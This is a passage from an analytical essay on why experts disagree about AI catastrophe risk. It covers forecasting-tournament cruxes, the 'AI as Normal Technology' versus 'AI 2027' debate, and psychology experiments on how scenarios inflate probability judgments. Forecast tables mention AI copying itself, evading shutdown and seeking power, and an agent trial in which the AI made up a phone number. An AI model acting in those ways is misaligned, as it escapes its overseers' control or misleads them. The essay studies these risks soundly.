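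Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. The concerned group knew that sceptics doubted theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics knew that their opponents considered alignment a hard technical problem and expected competition to make developers careless. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its force. But the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project, so Alexander's explanation looks weak.

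### What could narrow the gap by 2030

For each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the pair's disagreement would change, on average, if both people learned the answer to a question. The table shows the median change for some of the strongest cruxes, and for one question that would increase the disagreement between the groups.

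| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median probability | Concerned median probability | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | −5.4% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from ordinary instructions | 5% | 20% | −2.8% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | −2.1% |
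| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | −2.0% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 2% | 10% | −1.6% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | −1.4% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 3% | 20% | +10.3% |

The strongest crux is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds such abilities. The report gives the figures for two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 percentage points. If they don't, Yael would go down to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to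 about 19 points.

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, and the institute combined these estimates into 22%. At that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than the original 22.7. The institute reports a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently because it applied a percentage calculated on a logarithmic scale to a gap measured in points.

Even this small convergence depends on Blake being partly right about the test. Yael's 22.9% is the average of the two forecasts Yael might hold in 2030, weighted by Yael's 31.5% probability that the test finds dangerous abilities, so by that estimate the gap would not shrink on average. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake's doubts lower the combined probability to 22%. The groups would therefore move closer mainly if years passed without those abilities appearing, which would reassure the concerned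 group.

Sceptics can't expect to move far, for a similar reason. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would go up to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

The answers to some popular questions would not change the forecast of the median member of either group. These include whether the US economy grows by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government requires testing before AI systems are deployed. Participants didn't say how they would respond to several surprises at once, so a run of alarming or reassuring events might close more of the gap between the groups than the answer to any single question would.

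### Whose change of mind counts

Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't move at all. One said the researchers thought so differently from him that their change of mind might not be a reason to change his. But the median sceptic would go up to 1% if the median superforecaster from the tournament gave extinction at least a 5% chance by 2030.

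People may simply conform to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expect people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only after learning something important. Under either explanation, the groups disagree about who counts as an authority, so an announcement that convinces one group may not convince the other.

The concerned and sceptical groups also want different kinds of evidence. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it carefully would expect to work. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's median forecast to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. The sceptics were more interested in whether AI would seek power in practice and whether anyone would develop a technology able to kill everyone.

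### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer together when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The harms were extinction from AI, a 50% fall in the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives the median probability that at least one of these would happen in each period.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
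|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics see a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group a 40% chance. The groups agree less closely than those figures suggest, because at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all these outcomes than the median sceptic did. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and most research on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less.

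Much of the remaining difference is about timing. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that powerful AI might not spread widely. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

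The two groups still disagreed when disaster was defined less strictly. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which is ten times the sceptics' starting figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%. The gap was proportionally widest for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, which sceptics put at 0.02% and the concerned group at 12%. The concerned group thought an advanced system would probably develop goals for which killing people was useful or an acceptable side effect. Sceptics agreed that such goals were possible but saw no good reason to expect them more than other goals.

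Economic forecasts are a limited guide to people's views of AI risk, because people disagree about what fast growth would mean. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave a 2% chance. Across both groups, however, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that such AI existed.

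### Who the study leaves out

Choosing people with extreme views is a good way to find out why they disagree. Their reasons are easier to identify, and if answering a question wouldn't bring them closer, that question probably isn't the main source of their dispute. But the method can't show how many people hold each view, because the institute chose to put 11 people in each group.

It also does not show how people in the middle think. The institute looked for sceptics below 1% and concerned participants above 10%. The tournament's median AI specialist, at 3%, would have fitted neither description. Someone at that level might accept weaker versions of both groups' arguments, or have reasons neither group mentioned.

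Most of the sceptics were general forecasters, while most of their opponents worked on AI or AI safety. The study may therefore have found differences between two professions as well as between two views of AI. Sceptical AI researchers might have wanted different evidence than the superforecasters did.

### What "normal technology" means

A more recent dispute involves AI specialists on both sides. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". The scenario "AI 2027", released the same month, describes AI automating AI research and soon becoming superintelligent.

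Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They divide the path from a technical advance to its effects on society into four stages:

1. Developers improve what AI models can do.
2. Companies turn the models into useful products.
3. People learn to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and institutions adapt.

Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and a better model can't remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. AI does good or harm only once people deploy it, so society has many opportunities to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to effects nobody can predict.

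Many readers took "normal" to mean that AI progress would soon stall. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this new interest strange, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their view therefore doesn't depend on the first premise of the replacement doctrine, that larger versions of today's systems won't reach AGI. They compare AI to electricity and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

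*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label misleads in another way. The post describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee company heads leaving most big decisions to AI, and questions whether anyone would call that normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that "normal" describes how a technology spreads, and that a normal technology can still change society profoundly.

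### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 Kapoor met Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an article on what the two sides share, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

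It uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do nearly everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that:

1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
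4. AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before that year.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Today's AI must not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
8. Developers should be open about safety, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers.
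9. Governments need enough expertise to follow the industry.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

People with very different expectations agreed on the fourth point. When the article appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, who wrote "AI 2027", had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They wrote that they agreed "only barely" that it would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

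Because the two sides agree about the next few years, those years are also a poor test of who is right. Suppose both give an 80% chance that AI will beat experts on most benchmarks by 2028. If it does, a neutral reader will have no reason to favour either side. Similarly, in 2023, the best crux for 2030 would have removed only about 5% of the disagreement.

### Where the two sides still part

The two sides disagree most about what happens once AI can do AI research. "AI 2027" predicts that this will speed up progress dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in the laboratory alone. In their view, even with better designs, developers will need feedback from real-world use, which takes time.

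*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Two are that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. A third is that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability, so people who use AI become more capable too. Alexander, who had worked on "AI 2027", replied that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never treated biology as the limit.

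The definition affects which experiments could resolve the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. A contest between an AI system and one unaided forecaster would not test that prediction.

The other three disputed claims concern policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. The AI Futures Project agrees for weaker systems but expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment essential. It also rejects setting aside a class of "speculative" risks, and argues for preparing before a danger is immediate. A government could adopt the shared proposals on auditing and transparency without settling these disputes, but it would have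 to take a side when deciding how much to spend on alignment or whether to allow systems that are safe only if the controls hold.

### What evidence would move them

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. They think an impressive new model shouldn't change anyone's mind, because their argument already allows for rapid technical progress. These concessions are honest, but a government that waited for strong AGI before changing course would have lost the time to prepare.

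They plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system for AI abilities that could have large real-world effects. If AI gained those abilities, it would be easier to see whether slow institutions hold back its effects.

Between April and November 2025, the "AI 2027" team moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, which they attribute to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. They regard some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high scores on such tests show that AI can do the corresponding job. The joint article doesn't list events that would make either side give up its view, and one reader asked for such a list in the comments. The two sides said they were working together on measurements that could tell the two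 futures apart early.

A related project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), began in 2026 without the "AI 2027" team. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. Its members, who have a range of expectations about AI's future, give AI long, messy real-world tasks and study in detail how it performs.

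In the first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review into the App Store. The agent forgot where it had stored the right credentials and made up a phone number, and a person had to step in for one of these errors. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking the app's status.

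A single success on a simple app can show that something is possible, but not how often it works. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and present such tests as early warnings. They planned to test AI research next, which is closer to the subject of the dispute with "AI 2027". The results would be stronger evidence if both sides published predictions beforehand.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for shared goals in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They propose two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it, and rival powers must have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. Opponents could accept both goals without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, but they would still have to decide how urgently to pursue them.

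### Five kinds of disagreement

The two disputes contain several different kinds of disagreement.

| Kind | Sceptics and concerned participants, 2023 | "Normal technology" and "AI 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does capable AI tend to develop dangerous goals? | Can AI that improves itself overcome limits outside the laboratory? |
| Timing | Will AI displace humans as the main force around 2045 or 2450? | Will strong AGI arrive in the 2030s or much later? |
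| Definition | Does a disaster count if humanity recovers? | Does human ability include the use of AI? |
| Burden of proof | Can theory justify alarm before anyone has seen the danger? | Should governments prepare for "speculative" risks? |
| Values | Would a future shaped mainly by AI be bad? | Barely discussed |

The labels "sceptic" and "concerned" came from a single number, each person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. That estimate depends on what the person expects to happen, when they expect it, and what they count as a catastrophe. One sceptic might think that AI will never develop harmful goals, and another that it will become dangerous in 2200. If the institute had recruited people by their probability of any bad outcome within a thousand years, the median members of the two groups would hardly have looked opposed.

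The label "sceptic" implies a view about the burden of proof, and in this study it was fairly accurate. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before being persuaded. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point follows from evidence about AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussing AI changed so little.

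The camp labels convey almost nothing about people's values. Blake, who was classed as a sceptic, said he was concerned about the risk. Another sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone who knew only that they were sceptics would probably expect them to oppose precautions.

The label "normal technology" indicates a person's view about timing but not the reason for it, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed. The reason matters to anyone using the label to choose advisers, because it determines what evidence should change an adviser's mind. An adviser who expects AI to stop improving should reconsider after a major technical advance, while one who expects institutions to adopt AI slowly should reconsider if hospitals, courts and factories reorganise around it within a year or two.

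## Experiments on how scenarios change confidence

People often argue for a view of AI's future by telling a story about how events will unfold. Such a story can be unlikely as a whole even when every step in it is likely.

### Five likely steps

Consider an invented scenario with five steps:

1. AI does most programming by 2029.
2. It then greatly speeds up AI research.
3. One company pulls far ahead of the others.
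4. That company's government takes over the project.
5. A rival country attacks the project's data centres.

Suppose a reader gives the first step of a five-step story an 80% chance, and each later step an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that every step so far has happened is 80% after one step, then 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. Each step is likely, but the whole story probably won't happen. For the whole story to have an 80% chance, each step would need a chance of about 96%.

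Multiplying the figures gives the chance of all five events only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps happened. If the reader had given each event an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the events always occurred together, and zero if every possible future lacked exactly one of them.

The ending is also more likely than 33%, because a rival might attack the data centres for some other reason. If a third of the futures in which this story fails also include such an attack, the total probability of an attack is about 55%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks a particular story will come true, but a poor argument that its ending is unlikely.

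### Why an added cause makes an event seem likelier

A combination of two events can't be more probable than either event alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule. In their best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the question described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

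People are tempted to make this mistake about Linda because feminism fits her character, but in a scenario they are tempted mostly because one event seems to cause another. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was instead a second, unrelated man, only 29% of 90 students made the mistake, so the link between age and heart disease seems to have caused about half of the errors.

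Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another test, 171 students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude. Half of them saw a list that included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23% of this group ranked it above his being a drug addict. The other students saw a list that said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% of them ranked this above drug addiction. The second statement must be less probable because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence.

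In similar problems, the psychologists found that suggesting a cause tends to make people judge an event more probable if the cause explains the event well, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind unprompted. An ingenious step in an AI scenario could easily meet all three conditions, and readers may take their pleasure in seeing how something could happen as evidence that it will.

### A test on professional forecasters

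Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person estimated the probability of either an event in 1983 or the same event together with a possible cause. A group of 245 students answered similar questions. The table gives geometric means, a type of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers.

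| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Event alone | Added cause | Event and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |

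Mentioning an invasion more than tripled the forecasters' average estimate for a diplomatic break. Mentioning a price rise had a smaller effect on the oil question, perhaps because people who imagine a large fall in oil consumption already think of high prices. Experience with forecasting didn't prevent the error. But both estimates for a diplomatic break stayed below 1%, so the experiment doesn't show that a good story can make experts expect an event they had given almost no chance.

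Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman considered this a more realistic test of everyday reasoning than asking one person to compare both versions. Readers of a long AI scenario are in the same position, since they are rarely asked how likely the ending seems without the story.

People may have misread the question and estimated how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland, which can reasonably be a higher number. The psychologists checked this using students' estimates about the health survey. Students who made the error said on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. The first group therefore wasn't simply answering the second group's question, although the higher figure may have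 pulled their estimates up.

The meaning of the word "probable" can't explain everything either. In one experiment, students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones, and would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so it is the worse bet, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

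### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a causal explanation. Carroll (1978) tested this with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causal connections people come up with. Carroll proposed a simpler mechanism, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

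In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterwards, participants believed more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when later offered it. The cable result is weaker evidence about belief, because imagining the service may have made people want it. A change in desire is much less likely to explain the arrest result, because hardly anyone wants to be arrested.

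Picturing an outcome can raise confidence in hopeful AI scenarios as well as frightening ones. If picturing a Carter victory made it seem likelier, and picturing a Ford victory made that seem likelier, then a detailed story about AI curing most diseases should also make readers think that outcome is likelier. People who read only frightening scenarios and people who read only hopeful ones could come to disagree more about what will happen, even if neither group learned any new facts about AI.

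### Splitting a possibility into parts

How a question divides up the future also affects the answers. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but people generally give it a higher probability. The list reminds them of accidents they had forgotten and draws their attention to others.

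In the theory, each description has some support *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Breaking B into its parts usually increases its total support, which lowers the judged probability of A.

Suppose four AI scenarios cover every possibility, and each has a support of 3 when somebody describes it. The other three together should have a support of 9, but a person who thinks of them only as "something else" gives them 5. She then gives any one scenario a probability of 3 / (3 + 5), or 37.5%. If she judges all four separately, her answers add up to 150%. If she judged only two possibilities, one scenario and "something else", her answers would still add up to 100% (3/8 + 5/8).

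*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found this pattern among doctors. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians, and each estimated the probability of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164%, though only one of the outcomes can happen. The sample was small, so the true total could plausibly be between 134% and 194%, but even the lower figure is well above the 100% limit.

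The researchers then asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages, 78% and 21%, add up to 99%. People therefore overestimate an outcome when it has several alternatives that nobody has listed, rather than overestimating every outcome they are asked about.

Redelmeier and colleagues had told the doctors that other physicians were judging other outcomes, so the doctors had less reason to take the question as a hint that their outcome was worth considering. Tversky and Koehler tested the same explanation outside medicine. They had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though participants knew that their number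 was random.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether reading several stories about the future cures the overconfidence that one story may cause. He also sorted experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes were usually the better forecasters. Collins reports from the book that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

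Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and in which Japan's economy might develop. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan's account of Tetlock's book, reports that the experts' probabilities for the alternatives added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, in the Canadian case, the average total was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. The exercise had the largest effect on foxes who specialised in the country concerned.

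Support theory would predict this rise in the total. "Canada breaks up" is vague, but it is easy to picture Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta seeking closer ties with the United States. An expert who works through each of these events has trouble keeping in mind all the futures in which none of them happens. Specialists can supply more convincing details, which may explain why specialist foxes did worst.

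Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed strange possibilities, but this habit has drawbacks in other settings. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with a strong theory and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. A hedgehog forecasting AI might similarly avoid overrating unlikely futures but dismiss one that later happens.

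The loss of accuracy is less conclusive than the inflated total. A total of 158% for mutually exclusive alternatives is wrong whatever happens, while the loss of accuracy comes from two topics and depends on how events turned out. Canada stayed together, but if Quebec had left in those years, the experts with the most active imaginations might have looked unusually perceptive.

An analyst could make such answers total 100% by dividing each by 1.58, which would turn 40% into about 25%. This helps only if the exercise inflated every answer in the same proportion. If it inflated the answers for the breakup scenarios more than those for the quiet ones, the breakup answers would still be too high.

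### When more scenarios reduce overconfidence

Despite results like these, Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternatives to reduce overconfidence. They gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Some doctors saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and the others also saw three more diagnoses. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

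| | Two named diagnoses | Five named diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | about 19% | about 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

Naming more diagnoses halved the average probability assigned to gastroenteritis. Someone who has read one persuasive AI scenario could similarly temper their confidence in it by describing other futures in equal detail and dividing 100% among all of them, including the original.

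The two studies don't really conflict, because the tasks were different. The doctors' probabilities had to add up to a fixed total, so raising one meant lowering another. Tetlock's experts had no such limit and raised all their probabilities at once. Several AI surveys prevent totals like 158% by making respondents divide 100% among the scenarios.

A fixed total creates a different problem. The doctors gave more probability to the conditions outside the first two when the list named some of them. A survey that named four kinds of AI catastrophe and one good future could therefore produce gloomier answers than one that named one catastrophe and four good futures, even from respondents who thought carefully about every option. The AI Impacts question about long-run outcomes avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it offers as many good outcomes as bad ones. A scenario set whose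 authors deliberately left out favourable futures would be a poor basis for such a survey.

Longer lists can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with fever and headache who had taken steroids for years. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it named four more serious conditions as well, 32% did, although the facts about the patient were the same. The experiment doesn't show which group made the better choice, because catching a dangerous infection may justify some unnecessary scans.

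Scenario planners could reply that Tetlock measured whether probabilities were consistent and accurate, while a company may use scenarios to find precautions it would otherwise have missed. An exercise could make managers' probabilities worse and still improve their plans, for example by leading them to buy cheap insurance against a risk they had ignored. It could also lead them to spend too much on dangers they had imagined during the exercise. Neither the total of 158% nor the scan experiment can show how often either happens.

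### Questions that reduce the error

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students without statistical training what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one.

| Version of the question | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages only | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating the share over 55 | 159 | 31% |
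| Number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Number out of 100, after first estimating how many are over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Counting people makes it easy to see that men over 55 with heart disease are only some of the men with heart disease. Forecasters could do the same for AI by imagining 100 possible futures. They would first count the futures in which AI does most programming by 2029, then count how many of those also include much faster AI research, and so on through the scenario. Each added event can only lower the count or leave it unchanged.

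This might work less well for AI than for heart attacks, because nobody can survey 100 futures and similar attempts to correct people had little success on the Linda problem. Training in statistics reduced errors in the health survey, where students saw both questions together. But on the Linda problem, trained people did no better than others when they saw only one of the two statements, which is how most readers come across a scenario.

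### From floods and heart attacks to AI

These experiments were about elections, illnesses, floods and the breakup of Canada, not AI. The mechanisms don't depend on the subject, so the same errors probably affect readers of AI scenarios. The size of the effect on those readers is much harder to infer. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and warned that the results don't show how common such errors are in general.

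There are two reasons to expect a larger effect with AI. The physicians who judged the heart-attack patient could draw on published survival rates and their own experience, and their answers still added up to 164%. Nobody has comparable records of what happens after machines automate AI research. Also, a single added clause changed the forecasters' answers about diplomatic relations, and an AI scenario may run to many pages, with characters and dates.

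Other differences point to a smaller effect. Someone who has argued about AI for years already knows the usual stories, and a scenario adds less when its causes would have come to mind anyway. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read or imagined something, so they give little evidence of what people would believe a month later. Field's reading test, which did use machine learning experts, found no significant effect, but it was small and its texts weren't full scenarios.

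A direct test would randomly assign people to read nothing, one AI scenario, or two scenarios with opposite endings. Participants would then estimate the probability of each ending by any route, as well as the probability of the story itself. Reading a scenario might reasonably raise the estimate for its ending if readers learned about a route they had overlooked. If readers gave the whole story a higher probability than others gave its ending alone, they would be making the error Tversky and Kahneman found. Asking again several weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

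### The case for detail

A vague forecast avoids some of these errors but can hide its assumptions. Someone who says only that AI could start a war may be relying on all five steps of the invented scenario without noticing. Once the steps are written down, a critic can accept the first three and object that governments rarely take over private research. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

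Detail also makes a forecast easier to prove wrong. In the psychologists' example, "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" is less likely to be right than "between 3% and 12%", but it may be the more useful forecast. They proposed judging a statement by how much we would learn if it were true, multiplied by the chance that it is true. By this standard, adding a detail is worthwhile if readers learn enough from it to make up for the lower probability. A forecast has little value if it is almost certain to fail or if nothing could contradict it.

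A scenario as detailed as "AI 2027" will almost certainly get something wrong, so one wrong detail is weak evidence against the rest. Authors could make their scenarios easier to judge by giving a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps happen, and a separate probability for the ending by any route. In the invented scenario, the whole story would have a probability of 33%, and an attack on the data centres by any route would have 55%. If AI was not doing most programming in 2030, a reader would then know that the story was wrong but that the attack could still happen.

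## How AI scenario sets compare with events since 2023

Events can test a set of scenarios published without probabilities by showing whether the set covered what happened and whether its dated claims came true. Neither test is strict, because a set of long scenarios will contain something that resembles almost any event, and a claim made in every scenario doesn't help readers tell which one is unfolding. If a government publishes five such scenarios and the world comes to resemble the third, that doesn't show that the other four were bad choices.

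### The two British editions

The Government Office for Science wrote its first set quickly for a summit in November 2023 and warned that parts of it might soon look dated. By June 2026 it had rewritten every scenario. The table pairs each of the five old scenarios with its closest successor and shows how three of the scores changed. Take-Off combines two of the old scenarios. Augmented Growth has no row because it is new.

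| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability | Use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 3 → 5 | 5 → 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 1 |

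None of the capability scores rose, but they now describe more capable AI because the new scale starts from the AI of 2026. In AI Disappoints, systems have improved only somewhat since the early 2020s and investors are looking for the next big thing. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, though people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. A department that tested a plan against "capability 1" in 2024 would need to test it again.

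The Government Office for Science also explains the new name by saying that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", though it gives no probabilities. It has therefore dropped a future that it considered worth planning for in 2023. Access to AI in Slow Burn scores 2 in the edition's comparison with the old set but 3 in the scenario itself.

Scoring job losses separately from adoption makes much difference only for Augmented Growth, which scores 4 for adoption and 2 for displacement because firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. In the other four scenarios the two scores are at most one point apart, so wide use and job losses still mostly rise together.

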